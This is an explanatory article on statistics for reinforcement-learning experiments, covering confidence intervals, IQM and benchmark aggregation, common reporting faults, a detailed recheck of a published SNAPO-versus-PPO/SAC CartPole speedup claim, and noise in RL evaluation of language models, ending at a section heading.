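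Reporting the median or the IQM instead of the mean does not reduce the uncertainty on this task. The bootstrap interval is 20 to 480 for the median and 153 to 477 for the IQM, both wider than the interval for the mean. The median's interval extends down to 20 because a draw with three failures has a median of 20.

An author can also report the success rate directly. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) does this with Wilson intervals, a standard method for proportions that still works when every run succeeds. The interval is 92.9% to 100% for 50 successes in 50 runs, and 38% to 96% for the four successes in the example.

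### Pooling scores across a benchmark

Many papers make claims about a whole benchmark, such as a set of Atari games, with only a few runs per game. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, proposed a way to summarise such results. For M tasks with N runs each, it works as follows:

1. Rescale every score so that results from different tasks are comparable: x = (score − random score)/(reference score − random score). On Atari, the reference is an average human player, so 0 means random play and 1 means human level.
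2. Pool all M × N rescaled scores, drop the lowest and highest quarter, and average the rest. This is the IQM.
3. Draw N runs with replacement from each task separately, recompute the IQM, and repeat this 50,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form a *stratified bootstrap* interval. Drawing separately keeps the number of runs per task fixed, so no draw contains more runs from easy tasks than another.
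4. Plot a *performance profile*, which shows the share of all runs that score above each value τ:

F(τ) = (number of runs with x > τ)/(M × N).

Suppose the five runs above belong to Task A, where a human scores 420, and the benchmark has three more tasks.

| Task | Rescaled scores | Task mean |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.125, 1.15 | 0.875 |
| B | 3.0, 3.2, 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 | 3.4 |
| C | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.6 |
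| D | 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.1 |

The mean of all 20 scores is 1.24, which is above human level, although the method's average exceeds human level only on Task B. The median of the four task means is 0.74 and would not change if every score on Task D were five times higher. The interquartile mean (IQM) is 0.77 and excludes all five runs on Task B, four on Task D and the failed run on Task A.

The performance profile shows the share of runs that score above each threshold: 85% above 0, 60% above 0.5, 40% above 1 and 25% above 2. If two methods' profiles cross, neither method is better at every threshold. Agarwal and colleagues re-examined results from long Atari training and found that IQN, a successor to DQN, had more runs than Rainbow above a score of 2 but fewer above lower thresholds.

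"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" suggests reporting the *probability of improvement*, the chance that a run of one method beats a run of another on a randomly chosen task. It shows how consistent an advantage is, but not how large. A method that always wins by 1% gets the same probability as one that always doubles the other's score.

### When more tasks can replace more runs

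If single runs scatter equally on every task, with standard deviation σ after rescaling, the standard error of the benchmark mean is

σ/√(M × N).

If the standard deviation between runs is σ on every game, the mean over three runs on each of 26 games has a standard error of σ/√78, or 0.11σ. The mean for a single game has a standard error of σ/√3, or 0.58σ, and would need 78 runs to be as precise. Pooling runs across games also makes an experiment less likely to miss failures entirely. If each run has a 5% chance of failing, three runs on one game will include no failures 86% of the time, but all 78 runs will succeed only 2% of the time.

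The 75 runs on the other games don't support a claim about one game, because they don't show how often the method fails on that game. Agarwal and colleagues checked how often their confidence intervals contained the true value for one Atari method. Five to ten runs per game were enough for benchmark averages, but a single game's mean needed at least 20 to 30 runs, and on many games the intervals were still too narrow with 30.

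Pooling treats the chosen tasks as fixed, so the interval describes only what would happen if someone reran the same 26 games. Resampling the games as well as the runs accounts for how results might differ on other games, and it gives much wider intervals.

Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2023), whose paper *AdaStop* covers statistical tests for comparing agents, consider aggregating results across Atari games an open problem. A method that wins on most games might lose on the hard ones, and they know of no proper statistical guarantee for a ranking based on the number of games won.

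### The Atari 100k re-analysis

Agarwal and colleagues examined how researchers report results on Atari 100k, the benchmark used to compare SimPLe with Rainbow, which has 26 games and allows 100,000 steps per game. Most published results used three or five runs per game and gave a median over games without an interval. The re-analysis covered five methods, including the two adjusted versions of Rainbow by van Hasselt and colleagues (DER) and by Kielak (OTR). Including extra runs and a variant of one method, it took 18,200 training runs and roughly 2,400 to 3,600 GPU-days.

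Agarwal and colleagues ran each method 100 times per game, then drew small samples of those runs to see what a typical paper would have reported. The median scores varied so much between samples that some published comparisons were unreliable. For example, DER may be better than OTR, although the published medians suggested the opposite. A reasonably precise median required 50 to 100 runs per game.

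The median was also biased when runs were few. For a method called SPR, the expected median with three runs differed by 0.05 from the expected median with 100 runs. That is more than half of SPR's average lead of 0.08 over another method, DrQ, with standard exploration settings. The same difference for the interquartile mean (IQM) was only 0.006. Detecting a given improvement also took far fewer runs with the IQM than with the median.

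Some errors came from how scores were chosen rather than from the number of runs. The method CURL had 20 runs per game, more than most, but its published score was the best of ten evaluations during training, while other papers reported performance at the end. When Agarwal and colleagues scored another method, DER, the same way as CURL, it did far better than CURL's published result, so CURL's apparent advance came from the scoring rule.

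They found similar problems on other benchmarks. On Procgen, a set of 16 games with varying levels, several methods published as improvements had only a 50–70% probability of improvement, and one had 40–50%. The paper changed how researchers report results. Tanaka and Mahmood now describe bootstrap intervals for the IQM as one of the most popular measures of uncertainty in the field. But the paper did not immediately change how many runs researchers made. Mathieu and colleagues found that 11 of the 18 papers using the MuJoCo robot tasks at a major 2022 conference had three to five runs.

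### Bootstrap intervals from very few runs

With three runs on one task, a 95% bootstrap interval for the mean extends from the lowest score to the highest. Each bootstrap resample draws three scores with replacement, and all three draws pick the lowest score in 1/27 of cases, or 3.7%. This is more than 2.5%, so the lower end of the interval is the lowest score, and the upper end is the highest for the same reason. If scores are distributed symmetrically around the true mean, all three runs fall on the same side of it with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 25%, so the interval contains the true mean only 75% of the time.

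*How Much, Then Where* (2026) reports intervals of this kind for agents that act in text-based environments. It resamples three seeds, then the test items within each seed, and finds that all three intervals for the new method's advantage exclude zero. But the new method won with every seed, so resampling the seeds could never produce a negative advantage. If the two methods were equal, one of them would still win with all three seeds 25% of the time. The paper says that coverage is only approximate and relies more on the new method's nine wins in nine comparisons, which is stronger evidence. If the comparisons are independent and the methods are equal, one method would win all nine only 0.4% of the time.

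The formula in *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* gives confidence intervals that are too narrow when runs are few, because it multiplies the standard error by 1.96 regardless of the number of runs. Even if the scores are normally distributed, an interval meant to contain the true mean 95% of the time does so 88% of the time with five runs and 81% with three. Replacing 1.96 with the multiplier from Student's t-distribution for the number of runs would correct this.

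### Failures that the IQM removes

The IQM is hard to defend for a single task when the failures are real. In the example, it would be 450 whether the failed run scored 20 or 0. If that run had succeeded with 450, the IQM would have risen only to 460, while the mean would have risen from 370 to 456.

Patterson and colleagues found rare, severe failures of DQN in nearly every environment they tested. On Lunar Lander, some agents flew away and collected huge penalties until the episode timed out. On Cliff World, some learned to jump off the cliff immediately. Dropping these runs hides a weakness that a user would want to know about.

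They consider the IQM more useful across a collection of tasks, which is what it was designed for. Some Atari games are trivial and others nearly impossible, and both kinds can distort an average. But a researcher interested in hard games would still lose information by using the IQM. In the four-task example, if all scores on Task D fell to zero, the IQM would drop only from 0.77 to 0.74.

Agarwal and colleagues therefore offer other measures to accompany the IQM. The *optimality gap* averages how far each run falls short of a target, usually 1, counting runs that exceed it as zero. In the example it is 0.375, and 60% of that comes from Task D. Another measure averages only the lowest quarter of runs, which the IQM discards.

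### Uncertainty shrinks, but spread remains

Suppose the experimenter in the opening example trains 500 agents and gets each of the five scores 100 times. The mean is still 370, and its 95% confidence interval shrinks to about 355 to 385. No agent has a score in that range, and one in five still fails. For this reason, Tanaka and Mahmood object to using confidence intervals as a measure of reliability. A narrow interval shows that the experimenter knows the average well, but someone who will train a single agent needs to know how much scores vary between runs.

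The standard deviation does not shrink towards zero as runs are added, but a band of one standard deviation around the mean can still exclude failed runs. In the original five runs, this band starts at 173, well above the failed run. The same happened with PPO on pendulum-swingup.

A *tolerance interval*, which Patterson and colleagues recommend, estimates the range that will contain a given share of future runs. For a share of 90%, the calculation starts from the 5th and 95th percentiles and widens the range to allow for the limited number of runs. This allowance becomes very large in small samples. The chance that the range from the lowest to the highest of n runs contains at least a share β of all possible runs is

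1 − nβⁿ⁻¹ + (n − 1)βⁿ.

Suppose the lowest and highest scores from five runs are 20 and 480. An author can be only 8% confident that this range contains at least 90% of future runs. Reaching 95% confidence takes 46 runs. With five runs, an author can claim with 95% confidence only that the range contains at least about a third of future runs.

Tanaka and Mahmood prefer the simpler measure from the previous section, the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles as a share of the possible range. In the example, interpolating between the sorted scores gives percentiles of 100 and 478, so the measure is 378/500 = 76%. No run scored near 100, which shows how poorly five runs determine a 5th percentile. Tanaka and Mahmood acknowledge this but argue that even with five runs, the measure reflects the observed spread better than the standard deviation does. It also shows changes in reliability. When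 they added two kinds of normalisation to the networks, PPO's spread generally narrowed or its performance rose, while SAC's spread mostly stayed the same or grew.

An average learning curve can have a shape that no run followed. If each agent's score jumps from 20 to 470 at a different time, the average climbs gradually, and a reader may think the method learns steadily. One alternative is to highlight the complete curves of the runs at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles and draw the others faintly. With five runs, it is simplest to plot all five curves and print the five final scores, which takes little space and lets readers calculate whichever statistic they need.

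The measured spread across runs also depends on the task's episode limit. Patterson and colleagues compared limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps on Mountain Car. They found that short limits cut off the worst returns, which made runs look much less variable than they were.

### Including the difficulty of tuning

The statistics above describe runs with fixed hyperparameters. *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Jordan, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) aims to measure how well a method works without being tuned for each task. It requires a *complete* definition, in which the method sets its own hyperparameters. Most methods have no rule for this, so Jordan and colleagues drew new values at random from fixed ranges for every run. A method that works only with carefully chosen hyperparameters then has many bad runs, which count against it.

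They also replace ordinary rescaling with *performance percentiles*. If 80% of a reference method's runs score 460 or less, a return of 460 counts as 0.8. This takes account of how hard the last few points are to gain. To avoid choosing the reference method and task weights by hand, they use a two-player game. One player picks a method to maximise the score, and the other picks a task and a reference method to minimise it. The game's solution determines the weights, so a method gains little from doing well on many near-copies of one task.

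Jordan and colleagues compared 11 methods on 15 small tasks, with 10,000 runs per method and task. Two methods that adjust their own learning rates scored clearly higher than the rest, mainly because they rarely failed. With good settings, all 11 were close to optimal. PPO had the lowest score, but given its interval, it could rank anywhere from third to eleventh. The experiment used simple linear models on the tasks with continuous states, so it is not evidence about PPO with neural networks.

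This approach requires many runs. In a smaller experiment with four methods, the most cautious intervals never failed, but even with 10,000 runs they confirmed only a third of the differences between methods. Bootstrap intervals confirmed more than a third with 30 runs, but failed in 9.2% of experiments instead of the intended 5%. Jordan and colleagues recommend 1,000 to 10,000 runs, which is feasible for small tasks in fast code but impossible for most work on Atari or robots. Agarwal and colleagues address a narrower question, how well methods perform after tuning, so they can use far fewer runs.

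### Common reporting faults

An author can make the five example runs look much better by leaving some out.

| Runs included | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 370 | 197 |
| Failed run removed | 458 | 26 |
| Best three | 470 | 10 |

Removing low-scoring runs raises the average and makes the method look more reliable. Some researchers defend reporting the best run because a user can train several agents and keep the best. Agarwal and colleagues reply that "train five and keep the best" is a different method, which takes five times as much training. Five runs give only one result for that method, so testing it properly requires several groups of five. Patterson and colleagues also warn against replacing a run that diverged with a new seed, because the settings under test may have caused the divergence.

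A shaded band is nearly meaningless without a label saying what it shows. In the example, it could show one standard error (282 to 458), the bootstrap interval (192 to 472), one standard deviation (173 to 567) or the full range (20 to 480). Readers often take a narrow band for a 95% confidence interval, but with five normally distributed scores, one standard error on each side of the mean is only a 63% interval.

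Unequal numbers of runs distort comparisons of best runs, worst runs and full ranges, which become more extreme as runs are added. They also affect which method appears to fail. If both methods fail in 20% of runs, but the new method has three runs and the baseline ten, the baseline will show at least one failure and the new method none in 46% of experiments. The reverse will happen in only 5%. Unequal numbers need not bias a comparison of means, and extra runs for the noisier method can be sensible.

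Adding runs until the result looks good makes a false finding more likely. An experimenter might add five runs per method at a time, test for a difference at the 5% level after each batch and stop at the first significant result. With up to five tests, two equal methods will appear different about 14% of the time. Readers can't see that the experimenter would have continued after a different outcome, so the published result will look like an ordinary comparison.

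*AdaStop*, a test by Mathieu and colleagues, lets experimenters validly add runs in batches. They fix the batch size and the maximum number of runs in advance. After each batch, the test repeatedly shuffles the scores between the methods to estimate how large a difference chance alone could produce. It sets the threshold at each stage so that the total chance of a false alarm stays near the chosen level. In one example with a maximum of 30 runs, the test distinguished SAC from PPO on Half-Cheetah after five runs each. On Hopper, it distinguished SAC from DDPG and TRPO after ten runs each, but found no difference between SAC and PPO after all 30. With so few runs, the guarantee against false alarms applies to differences between the methods' whole score distributions. Mathieu and colleagues could prove it for differences between means only with large samples.

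## What is left of one published speedup claim once it is checked?

In May 2026, Goloubentsev and Karpichina reported that their method, Smooth Neural Adjoint Policy Optimization (SNAPO), solved a version of CartPole about 11 times faster than PPO and about 350 times faster than SAC. The comparison, in an appendix to their SNAPO paper, uses baselines at default settings, measures time in seconds, counts an average return of 475 as success and has three to five runs per method. Goloubentsev and Karpichina supply the code only on request, but they report enough numbers for a reader to redo most of the arithmetic. Both are executives of MatLogica, which sells the compiler they used for SNAPO.

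### How SNAPO learns

PPO and SAC treat the simulator as closed. They choose an action and observe the result, but they never use the equations that produced it. SNAPO needs those equations. Suppose the simulator computes the next state as s_{t+1} = F(s_t, a_t), and L is the loss that training should reduce. As Xu, Makoviychuk and colleagues (2022), in *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation*, explain for a related method, the chain rule then gives the effect of an action on the loss:

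∂L/∂a_t = (∂L/∂s_{t+1}) × (∂F/∂a_t).

A matching formula carries the derivative back from s_{t+1} to s_t. SNAPO applies it from the last step to the first, as SAPO did for the four-legged robot, to find how to change each network weight. This backward pass typically takes two to five times as much computation as simulating forwards, regardless of the number of weights.

CartPole's ending rule is a problem for such methods. A tiny change in a weight usually leaves the number of steps before the fall unchanged, so the derivative is zero and gives no direction for improvement. SNAPO therefore trains on a smoothed version of the task. At each step it takes the safety margin x, the distance left before the pole or cart crosses its limit, and computes

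σ(x) = ½ × (1 + kx/√(1 + k²x²)).

This value is close to 1 well inside the limit, exactly 0.5 at the limit and close to 0 beyond it. The constant k sets how sharply it falls, and was 20 on CartPole. The running product of these values is a soft version of "the pole is still up", and it changes slightly whenever the weights change.

SNAPO also needs an action that can change by small amounts. Goloubentsev and Karpichina replaced CartPole's two fixed pushes with any force between −10 and +10 newtons and kept the rest of the physics unchanged. They trained PPO and SAC on this modified task with its ordinary ending rule. They trained SNAPO on the smoothed version, in trajectories of 200 steps, but ran its final test on the ordinary one, with episodes of up to 500 steps.

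### The reported results

| | SNAPO | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Length of training | 200 epochs | 50,000 steps | 50,000 steps |
| Runs that reached 475 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Time to solve, in seconds | 4.99 ± 0.04 | 54.6 ± 5.1 | 1,729 ± 1,102 |
| Time for the full run, in seconds | 4.99 | 127.6 | 4,477 |
| Average final return | 499.5 | 500.0 | 438.5 |

Success meant an average return of at least 475 over 20 test episodes, whereas the older CartPole convention uses 100 episodes. SNAPO did not benefit from this more lenient test, because its policies averaged 499.5 and balanced for 500 steps after training on only 200.

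Both baselines came from Stable-Baselines3 and ran at its default settings, except that SAC collected 1,000 steps before it began to learn. Goloubentsev and Karpichina say they tuned no method. They call the comparison "out-of-the-box" rather than "best possible" and add, "we accept that as the cost of fairness."

But SNAPO has no widely used library to supply its defaults. Its smoothing constant was 20 on CartPole, although the paper gives 50 as the default, and its learning rate was 0.05, ten times the value in its gas-storage experiment. Its network had 121 weights on CartPole and 353 on Pendulum. Someone seems to have chosen these settings for each task, though perhaps after very few attempts. Goloubentsev and Karpichina do not report how many settings they tried.

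The baselines' networks were much larger. According to Stable-Baselines3's *Policy Networks*, the default is two layers of 64 units for PPO and two of 256 for SAC. On this task, the network that chooses actions therefore has about 4,500 weights in PPO and about 68,000 in SAC. SAC's two critics are each about that size. A 121-weight network might have been enough for PPO and SAC too, but nobody tested that.

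SAC's defaults are particularly unsuited to comparisons based on elapsed time. In *Getting SAC to Work on a Massive Parallel Simulator*, Raffin (2025) notes that SAC and its relatives are tuned for sample efficiency and probably need different settings when elapsed time matters. On a simulated four-legged robot, default SAC showed no improvement however long he trained it. It learned the task after he narrowed the range of actions, changed the network and reduced the initial exploration. The SAC example in Stable-Baselines3 carries the same warning as the PPO example, that the trained agents may not solve the task.

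### Steps instead of seconds

Goloubentsev and Karpichina give no count of environment steps for SNAPO, but their settings imply one. It trained for 200 epochs, with eight trajectories per epoch and 200 steps per trajectory:

200 × 8 × 200 = 320,000 steps.

They report PPO's time to solve only in seconds. If its 127.6 seconds were spread evenly over its 50,000 steps, it first passed the test after about

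(54.6/127.6) × 50,000 ≈ 21,400 steps.

By this estimate, SNAPO took less time than PPO but used about 15 times as much simulation. The even spread is an assumption, but SNAPO used more simulation even without it. All three PPO runs passed within 50,000 steps, so SNAPO used at least 6.4 times as many. Even if we add every step of PPO's periodic tests, a full PPO run comes to at most 300,000 steps, which is still fewer than SNAPO used.

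The formula for wall-clock speedup splits the result into its two parts. SNAPO processed 320,000/4.99 ≈ 64,100 steps per second, and PPO processed 50,000/127.6 ≈ 392. The speedup is therefore

(21,400/320,000) × (64,100/392) ≈ 0.067 × 164 ≈ 11.

SNAPO took less wall-clock time only because of its higher throughput, which more than made up for its larger number of steps. SAPO had the opposite result against PPO, using a quarter of the steps but taking twice as long.

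This recount complicates the paper's explanation of the speedup. Goloubentsev and Karpichina argue that each SNAPO update carries information from every future step of the trajectory, while PPO and SAC have to recover it by sampling the environment many times. If that were the whole explanation, SNAPO should have needed fewer steps than PPO. The argument fits the number of network updates better. SNAPO apparently made one update per epoch, or 200 in all, while PPO at its default settings would have made about 3,200 by the time it passed, 320 for each of ten batches. Each SNAPO update may well have been more informative, but each also used 1,600 fresh steps.

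SNAPO may also have needed fewer than the 320,000 steps it used. Its training had a fixed length, and the paper reports no tests along the way. If SNAPO had already passed by epoch 13, it would have matched PPO's estimated step count. Testing every few epochs would have shown whether it did.

The time advantage also depends on CartPole being one of the cheapest simulators in the field. By the break-even formula from the comparison of SAPO and PPO, SNAPO and PPO would tie if every step took an additional

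(54.6 − 4.99)/(320,000 − 21,400) ≈ 0.00017 seconds.

That is 0.17 milliseconds. In practice the tie would probably come sooner, because SNAPO would also have to work backwards through the additional calculations.

### What the two clocks include

Goloubentsev and Karpichina say SNAPO's 4.99 seconds include evaluation, but recording and compiling the calculation (2.08 seconds) and training (2.91 seconds) already account for the whole total. Leaving out evaluation probably makes little difference. If the final test had taken a full second, SNAPO's speed advantage over PPO would fall from 10.9 times to 9.1 times.

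Goloubentsev and Karpichina counted the recording time, which many papers leave out. *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments* (2026), for example, excludes 3 to 45 seconds of compilation from its throughput figures. If Goloubentsev and Karpichina had left out the recording time, they could have reported a speedup of 19 over PPO.

The baselines' clock is less clear. Each baseline stopped every 2,000 steps for a test of 20 episodes. Over a full run that makes 25 tests and up to

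25 × 20 × 500 = 250,000 steps,

five times as many as the agent trained on. Goloubentsev and Karpichina do not state whether they stopped the clock during these tests.

The difference could be large for PPO. If tests took half of its 54.6 seconds, its learning time would be 27.3 seconds and SNAPO's advantage would be a factor of 5.5. Half is only an illustration, since the actual share can't be calculated from the paper. Including the tests would also make the estimate of 21,400 steps too low, because tests take longer as the agent learns to balance, so early training would have run faster than average.

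Whether the timing included tests hardly matters for SAC. PPO's entire run, including any timed tests, took 127.6 seconds, less than 3% of SAC's 4,477 seconds. SAC's larger network would make its tests slower, but they are unlikely to account for much of its time.

The timing favours the baselines in two other ways. PPO and SAC stopped as soon as they passed a test, while SNAPO had to finish all 200 epochs. PPO and SAC also had up to 25 chances to pass by luck, while SNAPO was tested once per run. A smaller effect favours SNAPO. PPO was tested only every 2,000 steps, which took about 5.1 seconds, so its recorded time is perhaps 2.5 seconds too long on average.

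### Three PPO runs and two SAC successes

Judging by SAC's final returns, the paper's ± figures are apparently standard deviations calculated by dividing by the number of runs instead of one fewer. Two runs at the maximum of 500 and one at 315.5 give an average of 438.5 and, with that divisor, a standard deviation of 87.0, exactly as reported. With three runs, this method gives a standard deviation 18% smaller than the usual formula does.

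If the same applies to PPO's times, the usual standard deviation is about 6.2 seconds instead of 5.1. The 95% t-interval for its average time to solve is then

54.6 ± 4.303 × 6.2/√3 ≈ 39 to 70 seconds.

SNAPO's time varied so little that it adds almost nothing to the uncertainty. Dividing the range for PPO's time by SNAPO's 4.99 gives a speedup of about 8 to 14. "About 11 times" is a fair summary of these runs, and chance is very unlikely to explain the whole difference. The range covers only variation between runs, so if half of PPO's time went on tests, the correct speedup would fall outside it.

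Goloubentsev and Karpichina say they ran fewer baseline seeds because each baseline run took about 20 times as long as a SNAPO run. That is roughly right for PPO, but two more PPO runs would have taken just over four minutes in total, compared with about two and a half hours for two more SAC runs.

The SAC figure is based on much less evidence. One of the three runs never reached 475, so the average of 1,729 seconds covers only the other two. If the standard deviation again divides by the number of runs, those two took about 630 and 2,830 seconds, or 126 and 567 times as long as SNAPO. If it divides by one less, as is usual, they took about 950 and 2,510 seconds. Either way, "350 times" is the midpoint of two very different results. A t-interval from the first pair of times extends from below zero to more than 15,000 seconds, so it gives no useful lower limit.

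Leaving out the failed run flatters SAC. The expected running time, which charges the cost of failures to the successes, is

(2 × 1,729 + 4,477)/2 ≈ 3,970 seconds,

or about 795 times SNAPO's. On this measure the published figure understates SNAPO's advantage by more than half. It is still a rough estimate, because two successes in three runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 9% to 99%. The failed run had apparently reached a return of about 315 by the end, so it might have passed with a larger budget.

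### How much of the speedup comes from the method?

SNAPO differed from the baselines in both its learning method and its software. For SNAPO, MatLogica's compiler turned the simulator, the network and the backward pass into one fast machine-code program. The baselines ran in PyTorch, a general-purpose library, which exchanged data with a separate simulator at every step. The CartPole experiment changed both the method and the software, so it cannot show how much each contributed to the speedup.

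Another experiment in the paper comes closer to separating them. The task is deciding when to store natural gas and when to sell it. SNAPO took 47 seconds with the compiler and 636 seconds in PyTorch, while SAC took about 14,000 seconds.

| Comparison | Ratio from the reported times | Ratio stated in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| SNAPO in PyTorch ÷ compiled SNAPO | 636/47 ≈ 13.5 | 16 |
| SAC ÷ compiled SNAPO | 14,000/47 ≈ 298 | 363 |
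| SAC ÷ SNAPO in PyTorch | 14,000/636 ≈ 22 | none |

The stated ratios are about a fifth higher than the times imply. Both would be right if compiled SNAPO had taken about 39 seconds (636/16 ≈ 40 and 14,000/363 ≈ 39). The ratios probably come from an earlier, faster run and stayed in the text when the time changed, but this is a guess. The discrepancy does not affect the split, since dividing 363 by 16 also gives about 23.

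Compiling SNAPO accounts for a factor of 13.5 in the roughly 300-fold gap on gas storage. The remaining factor of 22 is the gap between SNAPO and SAC when both use PyTorch. Some of that probably comes from learning with the simulator's derivatives, but other differences contribute too.

SAC's training budget was 200,000 steps, and the 14,000 seconds appear to be the time SAC took to use all of them, at 0.07 seconds per step, which is close to its 0.09 seconds per step on CartPole. If so, halving the budget would have halved the speedup ratio. The two methods also used different amounts of simulation. SNAPO made 1,000 passes over 256 price paths, which comes to about 93 million simulated days if each path covers a year of daily decisions.

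The SAC configuration is also uncertain. A footnote gives two layers of 64 units as the default for both baselines, but the Stable-Baselines3 default for SAC is 256 units per layer. Either the gas-storage SAC did not run at default settings or the footnote is wrong. SAC was a reasonable choice, since Balaconi, Glielmo and Taboga (2025), in *Natural-gas storage modelling by deep reinforcement learning*, found that it performed best of several methods they tested in their own simulator of the gas market. Goloubentsev and Karpichina cite that work as an example of better results than those of their own baselines.

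#### What the split would mean on CartPole

Nobody has reported a PyTorch version of SNAPO on CartPole, so this estimate borrows the factor of 13.5 from the gas-storage task. SNAPO's 2.91 seconds of training would become 2.91 × 13.5 ≈ 39 seconds, with no recording time to add. PPO's 54.6 seconds would then be only 1.4 times as long, and the uncertainty about PPO's test time could easily cancel that difference. SAC's 1,729 seconds would still be about 44 times as long. The software could therefore explain most of the reported advantage over PPO, but most of the advantage over default SAC would need another explanation.

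The baselines could also be given faster software. Helmholtz's *stable baselines3*, a software-directory entry for the library, describes SBX, a version written in JAX, as up to 20 times faster. A full 20-fold gain would cut PPO's time to 2.7 seconds, below SNAPO's, and SAC's to 86 seconds. Those are best cases, and compilation would take up a noticeable part of such a short PPO run. Gains can be larger when the simulator also moves to the GPU. In *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments*, reimplementing the environment raised PPO's speed on a version of Pong from 854,000 to 35.5 million steps per second on the same GPU, a 42-fold increase. Farr (2026), in *Abstractions for Scaling Reinforcement Learning in JAX*, describes ordinary CartPole as a task on which a policy trains in seconds on one device.

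The software framework can also change which method wins. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that its new method, REPPO, is highly competitive with PPO in wall-clock time when it runs in JAX but performs somewhat poorly in PyTorch. For that reason, the paper's wall-clock comparison leaves out a competing method that exists only in PyTorch.

The paper attributes the CartPole speedup to the way SNAPO learns, but the 13-fold gain from the compiler supports a claim about the complete system. That gain is still useful to anyone who can use the compiler, and a buyer of MatLogica's software would care about the total time.

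### A task that suits the method

Goloubentsev and Karpichina acknowledge several of these limits. They call their default baselines "a performance floor" and invite better ones. They write that CartPole is the kind of task SNAPO was designed for, with a short horizon, smooth physics and a termination rule that is easy to smooth. In the same appendix, they test SNAPO's optimiser on six standard mathematical functions at three sizes each and report that it came first in none of the 18 cases.

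They also report a failure on Pendulum, where the agent has to swing a hanging pendulum upright. SNAPO averaged −1,253 over five runs, compared with the roughly −200 they give as typical for PPO and SAC after full training. The original penalty grows with the square of the angle θ from upright, but it has a break where the angle wraps around. SNAPO used 1 − cos θ instead, whose slope is sin θ. That slope is zero when the pendulum hangs straight down, so the agent gets almost no signal where it has to start moving. It learned to apply almost no force, which avoids the small penalty for applying it.

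The SNAPO paper includes no PPO or SAC runs of its own on Pendulum, and −200 is a demanding threshold for methods run with default settings. In Raffin's tuning experiment, default PPO was still at about −1,000 after 100,000 steps. SNAPO did fail on Pendulum, but the default PPO it was compared with on CartPole might not have done much better.

Xu and colleagues set out four conditions for a fair comparison between methods that use a simulator's derivatives and methods that don't. Some tasks should favour each kind of method, and some should be long and involve physical contact. The baselines should be state-of-the-art implementations, and the results should cover both sample efficiency and wall-clock time. Goloubentsev and Karpichina's reinforcement-learning appendix partly meets the first condition, because it includes Pendulum, but meets none of the other three.

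Xu and colleagues' results are better evidence that simulator derivatives can save time on hard tasks. Their method trained a simulated muscle-driven humanoid more than 17 times as fast as the best established reinforcement-learning method. Unlike SNAPO, it learns a critic and backpropagates through only short stretches of an episode, to avoid the unstable derivatives that long stretches produce. Its success makes SNAPO's approach more plausible but does not confirm the CartPole figures.

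The CartPole data support this claim: "We compared three methods on a continuous-force version of CartPole with known, differentiable physics. All five runs of compiled SNAPO, with settings we chose, reached an average return of at least 475 after 320,000 simulated steps and about 5 seconds of recording and training. Three runs of Stable-Baselines3 PPO at default settings first reached that return after an average of 55 seconds, possibly including test time, and an estimated 21,000 environment steps. Two of three runs of SAC at nearly default settings reached it within 50,000 steps, after an average of 29 minutes. We did not measure how much of the time difference comes from the learning method and how much from the software."

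## Do the same faults appear when language models are trained by reinforcement learning?

Untuned baselines, small samples and unclear budgets also distort comparisons between methods for training language models. Here, the environment is a set of prompts with a program that checks the answers. For example, the model receives a maths problem, generates a solution one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 otherwise.

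Most researchers use GRPO, the relative of PPO without a critic, or a variant of it. For each prompt, the model generates a group of answers, and GRPO compares each reward r_i with the rest of the group:

Â_i = (r_i − group mean)/(group standard deviation).

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the correct answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every answer gets 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

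Reinforcement learning runs for language models start from a model already trained on large amounts of text, so the seed controls less than in a robot task. *WinDOM* (2026), which trains a small model to find items on a computer screen, used the same starting weights in all runs. The seed determined which 8,000 prompts the model trained on, their order and the sampling of answers.

However, each run can take far more computing time. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used up to 16,000 GPU-hours for single runs on a model with 8 billion weights, and 100,000 for their longest run. The final score is usually the model's accuracy on a separate test, which may be very short. For example, AIME 2024, a popular test taken from an American school mathematics competition, has 30 questions.

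### Three sources of noise

If a model with accuracy p answers Q questions once each, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/Q). With 30 questions and p = 0.3, this is √(0.3 × 0.7/30) = 0.084, or 8.4 percentage points. An approximate 95% interval runs from 14% to 46%.

This error has two sources. The model samples its tokens at random, so it may solve a question on one attempt and fail it on the next. The 30 questions are also a small sample of those the organisers could have set. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested R1-Distill-1.5B, a small reasoning model from DeepSeek, ten times on AIME 2024. The model averaged 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between tests. At this accuracy, the formula gives a total error of 8.3 points. Because variances add, the choice of questions accounts for about √(8.26²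 − 4.8²) ≈ 6.7 points. Averaging ten answers per question would reduce the sampling error from 4.8 points to 1.5, but the 6.7 points from the choice of questions would remain.

The training seed is the third source. Suppose two methods have n runs each, and every trained model gives k answers to each of the same Q questions. The variance of the measured difference is then roughly

2τ²/n + d²/Q + 2a²/(nQk),

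where τ is the standard deviation of true accuracy between runs, d measures how much the difference between the methods varies from question to question, and a measures the random variation of single answers. Sampling more answers reduces only the last term. Adding questions reduces the last two, but only additional runs reduce the first. As Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out, researchers can ignore the choice of questions if they care only about those particular questions. They can't ignore it if they want to claim that a model reasons better.

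### How many runs does a small gain need?

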